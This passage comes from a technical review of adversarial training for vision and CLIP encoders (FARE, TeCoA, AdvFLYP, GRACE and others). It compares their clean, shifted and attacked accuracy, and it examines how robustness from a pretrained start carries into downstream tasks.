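Suppose the features are three numbers, for dog, cat and the colour of the collar, and the class embeddings are $(1,0,0)$ for dog and $(0,1,0)$ for cat. If fine-tuning changes a picture's features from $(0.8, 0.2, 0.5)$ to $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, they no longer encode the collar's colour. TeCoA's loss for that picture stays the same, while FARE's rises from 0 to 0.25.

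A larger model such as LLaVA may well need information about the collar, because a user may ask what colour it is. LLaVA's language model learned to use the features of the original CLIP encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops when a TeCoA encoder replaces the original. A FARE encoder can replace it without retraining the language model and with little loss on clean images.

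FARE's loss limits how much the next layer's scores can change. Suppose training has reduced the largest distance between an attacked image's features and the original encoder's features for the clean image to $r$. Because the attacker can choose $\delta = 0$, the new features of the clean image are also within $r$ of the originals. If the next layer computes a score $w \cdot h$, that score differs from the original system's score on the clean image by at most $r\|w\|$, with or without an attack. In practice $r$ is an estimate, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

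FARE also copies the original encoder's faults. If a pathology encoder gives very different features to the same tissue on two scanners, FARE trains the new encoder to do the same. However, a laboratory could apply FARE to a slide encoder that has no text encoder, using unlabelled slides.

### How much clean accuracy each method loses

*Robust CLIP* compares TeCoA and FARE on the small ViT-B/32 at a radius of 1/255. TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training. On other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy was close to the original CLIP's, and its robustness was slightly below TeCoA's.

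Two later teams retrained encoders with both methods on ImageNet and tested them on other datasets. The table averages results over the eight datasets both teams used, including cars, flowers, pets and satellite images. The figures at 1/255 come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which used AutoAttack. Those at 4/255 come from Chopra and colleagues, who used one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Training and attack radius | Images | CLIP (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) |
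|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Unattacked | 60.78 | 58.40 | 51.78 |
| 1/255 | Attacked | 0.08 | 23.95 | 35.29 |
| 4/255 | Unattacked | 59.31 | 44.66 | 38.75 |
| 4/255 | Attacked | 0.00 | 19.01 | 20.78 |

FARE lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy at the small radius and 14.7 at the larger one. TeCoA lost 9.0 and 20.6. The two teams' training settings differed, so the radius may not explain all of the increase. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE again had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in ten of eleven results, but the paper's new method beat FARE in most of them.

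The 11-point gap in robustness at 1/255 is harder to reconcile with the slight gap in *Robust CLIP*. Different training settings are a plausible cause. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA originally used a two-step attack for ten epochs, and that Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten attack steps and two epochs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used two steps for every method, and training with a weak attack may hurt FARE more than TeCoA.

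Larger models lose less clean accuracy when hardened. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that FARE at a radius of 2/255 lowered the clean ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-L/14 from 76.4% to 74.7%, and that of a ViT-H/14 from 77.2% to 76.8%. Under attack at the same radius, the hardened models scored 47.6% and 48.4%, respectively, while the original models scored zero.

FARE did poorly on EuroSAT's satellite images, as did ΔCLIP. At 1/255, clean accuracy fell from 38.3% to 28.7%, and accuracy under attack was 5.6%, worse than guessing. A laboratory that wants a robust encoder for slides should therefore use slide images in the hardening step.

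### Fine-tuning on web pairs

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* proposes AdvFLYP, which replaces ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from LAION. It uses the same contrastive objective as adversarial pretraining but starts from a CLIP model that is already trained.

Web captions are noisy, and attacks on badly captioned images can change the features a lot. A fuller version of the method therefore adds two penalties. The first keeps the features of an attacked image close to the features of the clean image and to the features the original CLIP produces for the attacked image. The second does the same for the predicted match between images and captions.

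The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets for ViT-B/32 models trained at 1/255 and attacked with AutoAttack at three radii. PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA that keeps the model's predictions close to the original CLIP's.

| Method | Unattacked (%) | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 | 16.57 | 2.49 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 | 17.00 | 2.26 |
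| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 34.94 | 19.01 | 4.15 |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 | 20.35 | 3.98 |

AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA in every column, but the attack radius affects accuracy far more than the choice of method does. Doubling the radius cuts accuracy roughly in half, and at four times the training radius accuracy is close to zero. FARE had the best clean accuracy in this comparison, at 59.45%, and its accuracy under attack at 1/255 was 20.97%.

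The penalty on features raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robustness about the same. The penalty on predictions raised accuracy under attack from 34.94% to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

The gain seems to come from the data at least as much as from the loss. The contrastive loss did not improve on earlier methods when the training data was ImageNet images paired with their class names. It did help when the images were paired with machine-written captions, but less than it did with image-text pairs from the web.

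*Finetune Like You Pretrain* also found that weak attacks can overstate robustness. One method it retrained was TGA-ZSR, which steers CLIP's attention with text. The paper that introduced TGA-ZSR, *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), reports robust accuracy 23.84% above FARE's, with a 3.41% loss of clean accuracy. The retrained version's accuracy at 1/255 was 37.93% under ten-step PGD, among the best in the comparison, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

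That collapse may not apply to the original model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* points out that TGA-ZSR was originally trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, and that the same setup works less well on ImageNet, which the retrained version used. The original TGA-ZSR paper also includes an AutoAttack test. Still, a PGD score without an AutoAttack score is no basis for choosing a hardened encoder.

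### The text encoder

Hardening the image encoder does not make the text encoder more robust. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, an attacker allowed to change one character reduced ordinary CLIP to 44.7% accuracy and CLIP with a FARE image encoder to 44.5%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE's idea to text. Their method, LEAF, trains the text encoder so that a sentence with a changed character keeps the features that the original encoder gave the unchanged sentence. Gradients are of little direct use for choosing a character, so the attack searches in two steps:

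1. It puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position where the loss is highest.
2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the worst one.

The attack is also not allowed to create a new English word. Otherwise it could turn "cat" into "car", and training would then teach the encoder that the two words mean the same thing. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% with FARE alone to 65.5%.

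With both encoders hardened, the ViT-L/14 scored 63.2% on attacked AG-News articles, but its ImageNet accuracy fell by another 2.1 points on clean images and 1.6 points on images attacked at 2/255. Training with a single random change per sentence added 9.9 points on text, about half of the 18.7 points gained by training with a full search for the worst-case change.

As with FARE, the new encoder can replace the old one in a larger system, here the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the rest of the system does not need retraining. The team hardened the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who changes the image and the text together.

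### Leaving CLIP's features behind

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's features, as FARE does, limits how robust it can become. They prefer to train LLaVA around an encoder that has already been adversarially trained. However, an encoder trained to classify ImageNet may discard much of the information a language model needs, and checking this by training LLaVA takes a lot of compute.

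The linear map they fitted from robust encoders to CLIP is a cheap test for this. If $h_r$ is the robust encoder, they choose the matrix $W$ to minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(h_0(x),\, W h_r(x)\big)$$

averaged over images. A linear map can rearrange and reweight the information in $h_r$ but cannot restore anything missing from it. If zero-shot classification with $W h_r$ works, the robust encoder has kept most of what CLIP's classification relies on. The AdvXL encoders passed this test. The projection plays no part in the final system, where LLaVA's own training connects the encoder to the language model.

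The table shows LLaVA's results with different encoders, with and without a strong attack at 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions. FARE and the AdvXL encoders were all trained at 4/255.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean (%) | Answers, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
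| AdvXL ViT-H, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-L, web pretraining only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The last encoder, from AdvXL, is the same size as the FARE encoder and beats it in every column, so it is the better choice when someone else has already done the pretraining. The comparison does not show that staying close to CLIP is what limits FARE, because the AdvXL encoder was also trained on far more attacked images.

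In principle, FARE's loss allows complete robustness. It sets the same target for all images within $\epsilon$ of a photograph, and two different photographs are almost never close enough for their targets to conflict. Learning this behaviour for photographs outside the training set is harder, and more data would help FARE there too.

### Combining several encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by using three encoders. Their system, ZePAD, hardens two public encoders with different pretraining and trains a third from scratch on the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system weights the three answers by confidence. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from encoder $i$, its weight is proportional to

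$$c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

For example, if the clean encoder has 95% confidence and the other two have 60%, the three values are about 3.66, 0.81 and 0.81, so the clean encoder gets 69% of the vote. The clean encoder should be most confident on clean images and less confident on attacked ones, where the hardened encoders would then get most of the vote.

For ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on clean images and from 13.1% to 87.0% on attacked ones. The attack radius was 10/255, larger than in any of the CLIP tests above.

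These figures are not comparable with the CLIP results, because the attacker in ZePAD's main experiments builds the perturbation on one public encoder and has no access to the finished system. In an ablation on animal photographs, the public encoder alone scored 35.5% under attack, the three-encoder system without adversarial training scored 59.4%, and the full system scored 74.7%. More than half of the gain therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted. An attacker with access to the clean encoder could try to make it confidently wrong, and the weighting would then favour the wrong answer.

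The gain on clean images is also easy to explain, because an encoder trained on house numbers will usually recognise them better than one trained only on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-10, where the public encoder was already suitable, clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. ZePAD also has to run three encoders on every image.

### Setting robustness by averaging weights

Training a model against attacks bounded in one norm leaves it vulnerable to attacks bounded in another. A per-pixel limit of 4/255 rules out any large change to a single pixel, but a Euclidean limit of 4 lets an attacker switch 16 pixel values from 0 to 1. With methods that train against several norms at once, each change to the balance between norms requires a new training run.

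Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoid these runs by averaging weights, as WiSE-FT does for natural shifts. They begin with a classifier that is robust under the per-pixel limit and fine-tune copies of it briefly, one for the Euclidean limit, one for a limit on the sum of all changes, and one on clean images. A "soup" then has the weights

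$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $\theta_k$ are the weights of the individual models. Changing the $w_k$ changes the type and level of robustness with no further training.

The two-feature example from the theory of adversarial training illustrates this in a linear model. With the first weight scaled to 1, the best weights are $(1, 10)$ for clean data and about $(1, 0.2)$ under attack. The table gives the accuracy of mixtures of these two sets of weights, with the same attack as before.

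| Share of the clean model | Weights | Unattacked (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $(1,\ 0.20)$ | 84.6 | 69.1 |
| 10% | $(1,\ 1.18)$ | 86.7 | 62.8 |
| 20% | $(1,\ 2.16)$ | 88.3 | 50.1 |

Deep networks are not linear, so averaging the copies works only because they all come from the same robust model. Croce and colleagues note that briefly fine-tuning an ordinary classifier for a new norm does not work well.

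Soups of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks also moved smoothly between types of robustness. Some were more robust under a given norm than the model fine-tuned for it. But training against all three norms together protected better against an attacker who can choose the norm. It kept 47.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified under every attack, compared with 42.0% for the best soup.

The team also used soups for natural shifts. They tried 460 combinations of four ImageNet models, some with negative weights, and used 1,000 labelled images from each test set to choose the best combination for it. In further tests, about 100 images were enough to choose well. Over eight test sets, these soups averaged 64.2%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary training and 60.1% for AdvProp, a method that trains on clean and attacked images together.

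Most of the lead over AdvProp comes from one test set, whose pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The soup chosen for that set scored 67.0%, against 39.0% for AdvProp. Over the other seven sets, the soups lead by only 0.7 points, even though they used labelled images from each shift. A single soup for all eight sets averaged 59.5%, slightly below AdvProp.

Soups would suit a laboratory that has a hundred labelled slides from a new hospital and several hardened copies of one encoder. These experiments used classifiers trained with labels, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on CLIP. Averaging the weights of CLIP and its FARE version would be an easy first test.

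### Clean, shifted and attacked images together

Chopra and colleagues try to get all three kinds of accuracy from a single training run. Their method, GRACE, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet, so it adapts the model and hardens it at the same time. It has three parts:

- LoRA limits how far the model can move from its original weights.
- A second loss attacks the images and the weights at once, which pushes training towards flat regions as sharpness-aware minimisation does. Layers with more curvature get perturbations of higher rank.
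- An alignment loss compares three feature vectors for each image: from the clean image, from the attacked image, and from the model with perturbed weights.

The alignment loss is $\sqrt{|\det G|}$, where $G$ holds the dot products of the three vectors. This is the volume of the box they span, which is close to zero when all three nearly coincide, but also when only two do, wherever the third one points. A model could therefore have a low loss even when an attack moves the features a long way.

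The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-B/32 models. The attack is again one of the four in AutoAttack, at 4/255, and the shifted sets are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted sets | Shifted sets, attacked | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.35 | 0.00 | 55.58 | 0.00 | 32.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86 | 0.00 | 55.98 | 0.00 | 22.47 |
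| TeCoA | 52.54 | 24.40 | 37.18 | 17.26 | 5.11 |
| FARE | 47.38 | 13.94 | 38.47 | 12.62 | 5.97 |
| GRACE | 74.21 | 25.44 | 54.41 | 20.55 | 20.02 |

GRACE is as robust as TeCoA and loses less than a point of ImageNet accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That would be remarkable, since adversarial training nearly always lowers accuracy by much more. Given what happened to TGA-ZSR, the claim needs testing with the full AutoAttack suite.

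The average in the paper's summary also masks a loss of accuracy on difficult natural photographs. The paper reports that GRACE raises "average adversarial" accuracy from 8.82% to 22.44%, but a quarter of this average is accuracy on unattacked photographs from ImageNet-A and a similar set. CLIP scored 35.30% on those photographs and zero under attack, which averages to 8.82%. GRACE scored 22.67% on the photographs and about 22% under attack. It therefore improved accuracy under attack by more than the summary suggests, but lost more than 12 points on the photographs.

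Chopra and colleagues attribute the damage from earlier methods partly to how far the weights move. TeCoA changed the weights by 47% of their original size, FARE by 43% and GRACE by 9%. The paper's other results fit this explanation less well. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by 38% but reduced zero-shot accuracy on the eight other datasets by only 2.1 points, while PMG-AFT changed them by 13% and reduced accuracy by 14.1 points.

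LoRA seems to help. TeCoA with LoRA scored 60.0% on ImageNet, compared with 52.5% without it, and matched GRACE on the mixed "adversarial" average.

### Hardened CLIP on natural variation

Jia and colleagues included six hardened CLIP models, four from FARE and two from TeCoA, in their tests on misleading labels, ImageNet-A and generated animals. These models were about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but did worse in most of the harder tests. They averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, both below ordinary CLIP. In heat maps, their attention was smoother than CLIP's but still focused on the text.

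Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic perturbations does not make models robust to natural variation and can make them more vulnerable to it. ImageNet-A results from other teams are consistent with this. In the table above, ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered CLIP's score by 10 points, while TeCoA and FARE lowered it by about 27, so most of their loss comes from the hardening. Even at the much smaller radius of 1/255, PMG-AFT lowered the score from 29.7% to 12.3%.

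A likely reason is that recognizing difficult photographs requires fine detail. In ImageNet-A the object is often small or partly hidden, and the few pixels that identify it are easy for an attacker to change, so adversarial training makes the encoder rely on them less. If that is right, some loss in accuracy comes with robustness, and a better training recipe can reduce it only so far.

Jia and colleagues suggest more varied training data and contrastive adversarial training as remedies. AdvFLYP uses both. With its penalties, it scored 13.3% on ImageNet-A, one percentage point more than PMG-AFT but less than half of CLIP's score before hardening.

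## What downstream models inherit from an adversarially trained start

An adversarially trained starting model (a robust start) usually has lower accuracy on its pretraining task than one trained in the ordinary way (a standard start). After adaptation to another task, however, a model from a robust start may be more accurate than one from a standard start on clean images, on corrupted or naturally shifted images, or on attacked images. These gains don't always occur together, and the training radius that gives the best clean accuracy is often far too small to protect against attacks.

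### Clean images

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, using both ordinary training and adversarial training at Euclidean radii between 0.01 and 5. They then adapted the networks to 12 smaller datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the results from the best standard start and the best robust start, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

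| Dataset | Probing, standard | Probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food-101 | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
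| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Textures | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

With linear probing, the robust start gained 5.2 points on average, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average gain was only 0.8 points. The gain was statistically significant on eight datasets, and the two starts were practically tied on the other four. A smaller gain is to be expected, since full fine-tuning can change features that a probe has to use as they are.

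The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. Training at such small radii hardly changes the model. A ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet with ordinary training, 74.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 62.8% at a radius of 3. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image moves each value by less than 0.1/255, while a change of length 3 moves it by about 2/255. Most of the starting models that did best on clean images therefore had little training against attacks of the usual size.

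Adversarial pretraining with a large perturbation radius can reduce clean accuracy on some downstream datasets. After full fine-tuning, a DenseNet-161 adversarially pretrained at radius 3 beat the same model with standard pretraining on both CIFAR datasets, but scored 1.9 points lower on Caltech-256 and 2.7 points lower on Pets.

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best radius depends on how fine the important details are. Suppose two classes differ only in the value of a single pixel, by 0.5. A network trained to ignore any change of length up to 1 cannot use that pixel. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 224 turns each pixel into a block of about 49. The same difference then has a length of $0.5\times\sqrt{49} = 3.5$, and the network can use it.

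To test this, the team shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. This made the accuracy curves for different radii look much like those for CIFAR. The team acknowledges that resolution is only a crude stand-in for fine detail. If the explanation is right, a diagnosis that depends on small features of cell nuclei would need a small radius.

### A bound for shifted data

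Yi and colleagues, who also probed BERT's hidden states, prove a bound on how a pretrained model behaves on a new task's data when the inputs shift slightly. Let $Q_0$ be the pretraining distribution and $P_0$ the task's reference distribution, and suppose the loss is always between 0 and $M$. The bound covers the worst distribution that anyone can make by moving each input by at most $r$ per pixel value. The risk on that worst distribution equals the adversarial risk at radius $r$. If it is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}$ around $Q_0$, then

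$$R_{\text{adversarial}}(P_0) \le \varepsilon_{\text{pre}} + 2M\,\text{TV}(P_0, Q_0)$$

where the total variation distance is

$$\text{TV}(P_0,Q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |dP_0(x) - dQ_0(x)|$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound holds because the worst loss near each image lies between 0 and $M$, so its average under $P_0$ can exceed its average under $Q_0$ by at most $M\int|dP_0 - dQ_0|$, which is $2M$ times the distance.

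If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $M = 1$. Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}} = 0.1$. At a distance of 0.2, the bound limits the error rate to 50%. At a distance of 0.5, the second term alone is 1, so the bound holds even for a model that is always wrong.

Real datasets easily reach that distance. The best possible accuracy at guessing which of two equally common distributions an image came from is $(1+\text{TV})/2$, so a distance of one half corresponds to 75% accuracy. Telling ImageNet photographs from enlarged CIFAR images should be much easier than that. Even ImageNet and its close copy ImageNet-V2 may be too far apart. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a classifier to estimate that 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs were more than five times as likely under ImageNet-V2 as under ImageNet. If those estimates are right, the distance is at least $0.808\times0.8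 \approx 0.65$.

The factor of 2 can be removed, because the regions where $P_0$ exceeds $Q_0$ contribute only half of the integral. The bound is then somewhat informative up to a distance near 1, but that would not help much with CIFAR.

The theorem also assumes that each input has the same expected loss in both tasks, which doesn't fit a change from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10's ten. It gives a reason to try robust starts, but it applies to the weights before fine-tuning, so only experiments can show whether such starts help after adaptation.

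### Corrupted images after fine-tuning

Yi and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at their strongest level. With ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy was 69.69% after standard pretraining and 70.68% after adversarial pretraining. The adversarially pretrained model did slightly worse on nine of the 15, and nearly half of the average gain came from impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 22.58% to 29.39%.

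The fine-tuning method mattered more than the start. Adversarial fine-tuning with a per-pixel limit raised the standard start's result by more than four points, to 73.86%. With a Euclidean limit, the standard start reached 71.87% and the robust start 73.89%, so a robust start can also help when fine-tuning is adversarial.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, reach the opposite conclusion, that adversarial pretraining does not help with corrupted images in later tasks. They fully fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, trained with radii of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, to detect objects in COCO photographs and to label every pixel in ADE20K scenes. They tested the models on images with the same 15 types of corruption as ImageNet-C.

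The relative drop is the share of its clean score that a model loses on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, the network trained at radius 0.1 had the smallest drop of the four networks. After fine-tuning, it had the largest drop on both COCO and ADE20K, where networks trained at larger radii scored lower on clean images but lost a smaller share of their score.

This shows that robustness on ImageNet-C is a poor guide to robustness on a later task. Adversarial pretraining may still be useful, since the networks with more of it had smaller drops. But a model with a smaller relative drop can still perform worse on corrupted images. For example, one hypothetical detector might fall from 40 to 24 on corrupted images and another from 35 to 22. The second loses 37% of its score instead of 40%, but still scores lower on the corrupted images.

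| | Yi and colleagues | Yamada and Otani |
|---|---|---|
| Later task | Classifying CIFAR-10 images | Detecting objects, labelling pixels |
| Main comparison | Standard and robust starts | Robust starts with different radii |
| Measure | Accuracy on corrupted images | Share of the clean score lost |
| Result | Robust start about one point better | Larger radius, smaller drop but lower clean score |

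The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Both studies used corruptions, so they are weak evidence about natural shifts, such as data from a new hospital.

Yamada and Otani also tested networks hardened with augmentation instead of attacks, and for these networks the adaptation method made a clear difference. With the encoder frozen, noise cut the ADE20K score of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 49%, but cut the scores of two hardened ResNet-50s by only 18% and 20%. After full fine-tuning, the hardened networks still lost less than the ordinary one on COCO and ADE20K, but an ordinary Swin transformer of similar size lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. This last result doesn't contradict the one-point gain in the ResNet-34 experiment, because it concerns a different kind of hardening.

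### From robust features to a linear head

For attacked images, there is a more useful bound when the encoder stays frozen. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, consider a linear head with one row of weights $W_j$ per class, so that the score of class $j$ is $W_j\cdot h(x)$. If an attack moves the features by $\Delta h$, the lead of the predicted class $y$ over class $j$ changes by $(W_y - W_j)\cdot\Delta h$. This is at most $\|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|_2$ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

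$$\|\Delta h\|_2 < \min_{j\neq y}\frac{(W_y - W_j)\cdot h(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}$$

Suppose a picture has features $(0.8, 0.2, 0.5)$ for dog, cat and collar, and the class weights are $(1,0,0)$ for dog and $(0,1,0)$ for cat. The dog score is 0.6 higher than the cat score, and the difference between the weights has length $\sqrt{2}$. An attack must therefore move the features by at least $0.6/\sqrt{2}\approx0.42$ to change the prediction from dog to cat. A larger move doesn't always change the prediction, since changing only the collar feature by 1 leaves both scores the same.

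A second result limits the average rise in the loss. With the standard classification loss,

$$\text{average rise} \le 2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2 \times \text{average of the largest } \|\Delta h\|_2$$

A user can estimate the second factor on unlabelled images from the new task before training anything. The bound is loose, so it works better as a warning than as a prediction of the loss. In the experiments, the average feature movement was 12 to 55 times as large as needed to account for the actual rise in the loss.

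Nern and colleagues tested two adversarially pretrained encoders, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100. They adapted each with ordinary training on clean images. Each cell in the last three columns gives percent accuracy without and with an attack. The two encoders take images of different sizes, so comparisons are fair only within a row.

| Pretraining | New task | Average feature movement | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
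|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intel scenes | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel scenes | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
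| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |

An attack moved the ImageNet encoder's features by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet images and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The linear probe's robustness on Fashion-MNIST was zero. The encoder's robustness did not extend to images so unlike its pretraining data, just as ΔCLIP's did not extend to satellite images.

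Full fine-tuning changes the features, so it can destroy or build robustness. The CIFAR-100 encoder's features moved by 0.98 on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning and by 8.93 afterwards, and robust accuracy fell to 3.9%. For the ImageNet encoder on Fashion-MNIST, probing followed by fine-tuning reduced the movement from 53.2 to 5.1. The measurement before adaptation is therefore a poor guide to robustness after full fine-tuning, although a very high value is a reason not to rely on a frozen encoder.

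### Adversarial adaptation from a standard start

Adversarial training during adaptation might make adversarial pretraining unnecessary. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), Hua, Gu and colleagues tested this with six adaptation methods, all using adversarial training at a radius of 8/255: full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, adapters (small added modules), training only the bias terms, and visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable tokens to each layer's input. They compared ordinary ImageNet, CLIP, and robust ImageNet starts, using two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B) on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256.

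With standard ImageNet pretraining, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Full fine-tuning was the most robust method with this pretraining, presumably because it can change the fragile features. A linear head can only separate classes using the existing features, which doesn't help if an attack can push the features of one class into the region of another.

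CLIP was no better than the ordinary ImageNet start, despite its much larger pretraining set, and both did far worse than the robust ImageNet start. This would be expected from CLIP's zero accuracy under zero-shot attack. The robust start did best with every method, architecture and dataset in the comparison.

The choice of method also changed with the robust start. The Swin models' average robust accuracy over the two datasets was then 54.1% with full fine-tuning, 53.6% to 55.2% with the four methods that train a small part of the network, and 45.9% with linear probing.

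### Robust linear initialisation

Hua and colleagues then repeated the adaptation from the robust start without adversarial training, so any remaining robustness had to come from pretraining. On Caltech-256, linear probing kept at least 20 percentage points more robust accuracy than the other methods. Adversarial training during adaptation accounted for only 13% of the linear probe's final robustness, compared with 99% for full fine-tuning of the Swin model.

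Their method, robust linear initialisation, tries to get both kinds of robustness:

1. Freeze the robust encoder and train the new head on attacked images.
2. Use that head as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning, with either all the weights or a parameter-efficient method.

This is the adversarial version of probing before fine-tuning, and it is also meant to avoid the feature distortion that a randomly initialized head causes. The table gives average percentages over five datasets for a Swin transformer, with a ten-step attack at 8/255.

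| Second step | Random head, clean | Trained head, clean | Random head, attacked | Trained head, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.3 | 84.0 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Adapters | 77.9 | 80.0 | 42.4 | 43.3 |
| LoRA | 77.7 | 81.4 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| Bias terms only | 79.1 | 81.1 | 43.7 | 44.2 |

Across the four methods, the trained head raised accuracy by an average of 3.88 points on clean images and 2.44 under attack. Most of the gain comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy after full fine-tuning rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. Without that dataset, the average gains are 2.3 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack. On photographs of 200 bird species, the trained head lowered robust accuracy for all three parameter-efficient methods, by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

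Stanford Dogs is also unusually easy for a model pretrained on ImageNet, because its photographs come from ImageNet. Adversarial linear probing alone scored 91.55% on clean images and 45.45% under attack. Full fine-tuning from the trained head scored 91.55% and 45.57%. Fine-tuning therefore added almost nothing, and the large gain over a random head came from leaving good features nearly unchanged.

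The ten-step attack overestimates robustness in some of these results. On Stanford Dogs at the same radius, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 45.45% under that attack to 30.9% under AutoAttack. This put it below LoRA with a random head (32.4%), which it had beaten under the weaker attack. Hua and colleagues point out that the encoder's own adversarial training used a radius of only 4/255. At that radius, the probe's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.5%, compared with 63.3% for LoRA. Inherited robustness seems to fade beyond the radius used in pretraining, and further robustness has to come from adversarial training during adaptation.

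The trained head still helped in the stronger test, with an average gain of 3.5 points. That test used AutoAttack at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

The method is slow because it needs two rounds of adversarial training. A head from ordinary linear probing takes less time and gives part of the benefit. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached a robust accuracy of 49.1% with a random head, 52.9% with an ordinary probe's head and 55.4% with an adversarially trained one.

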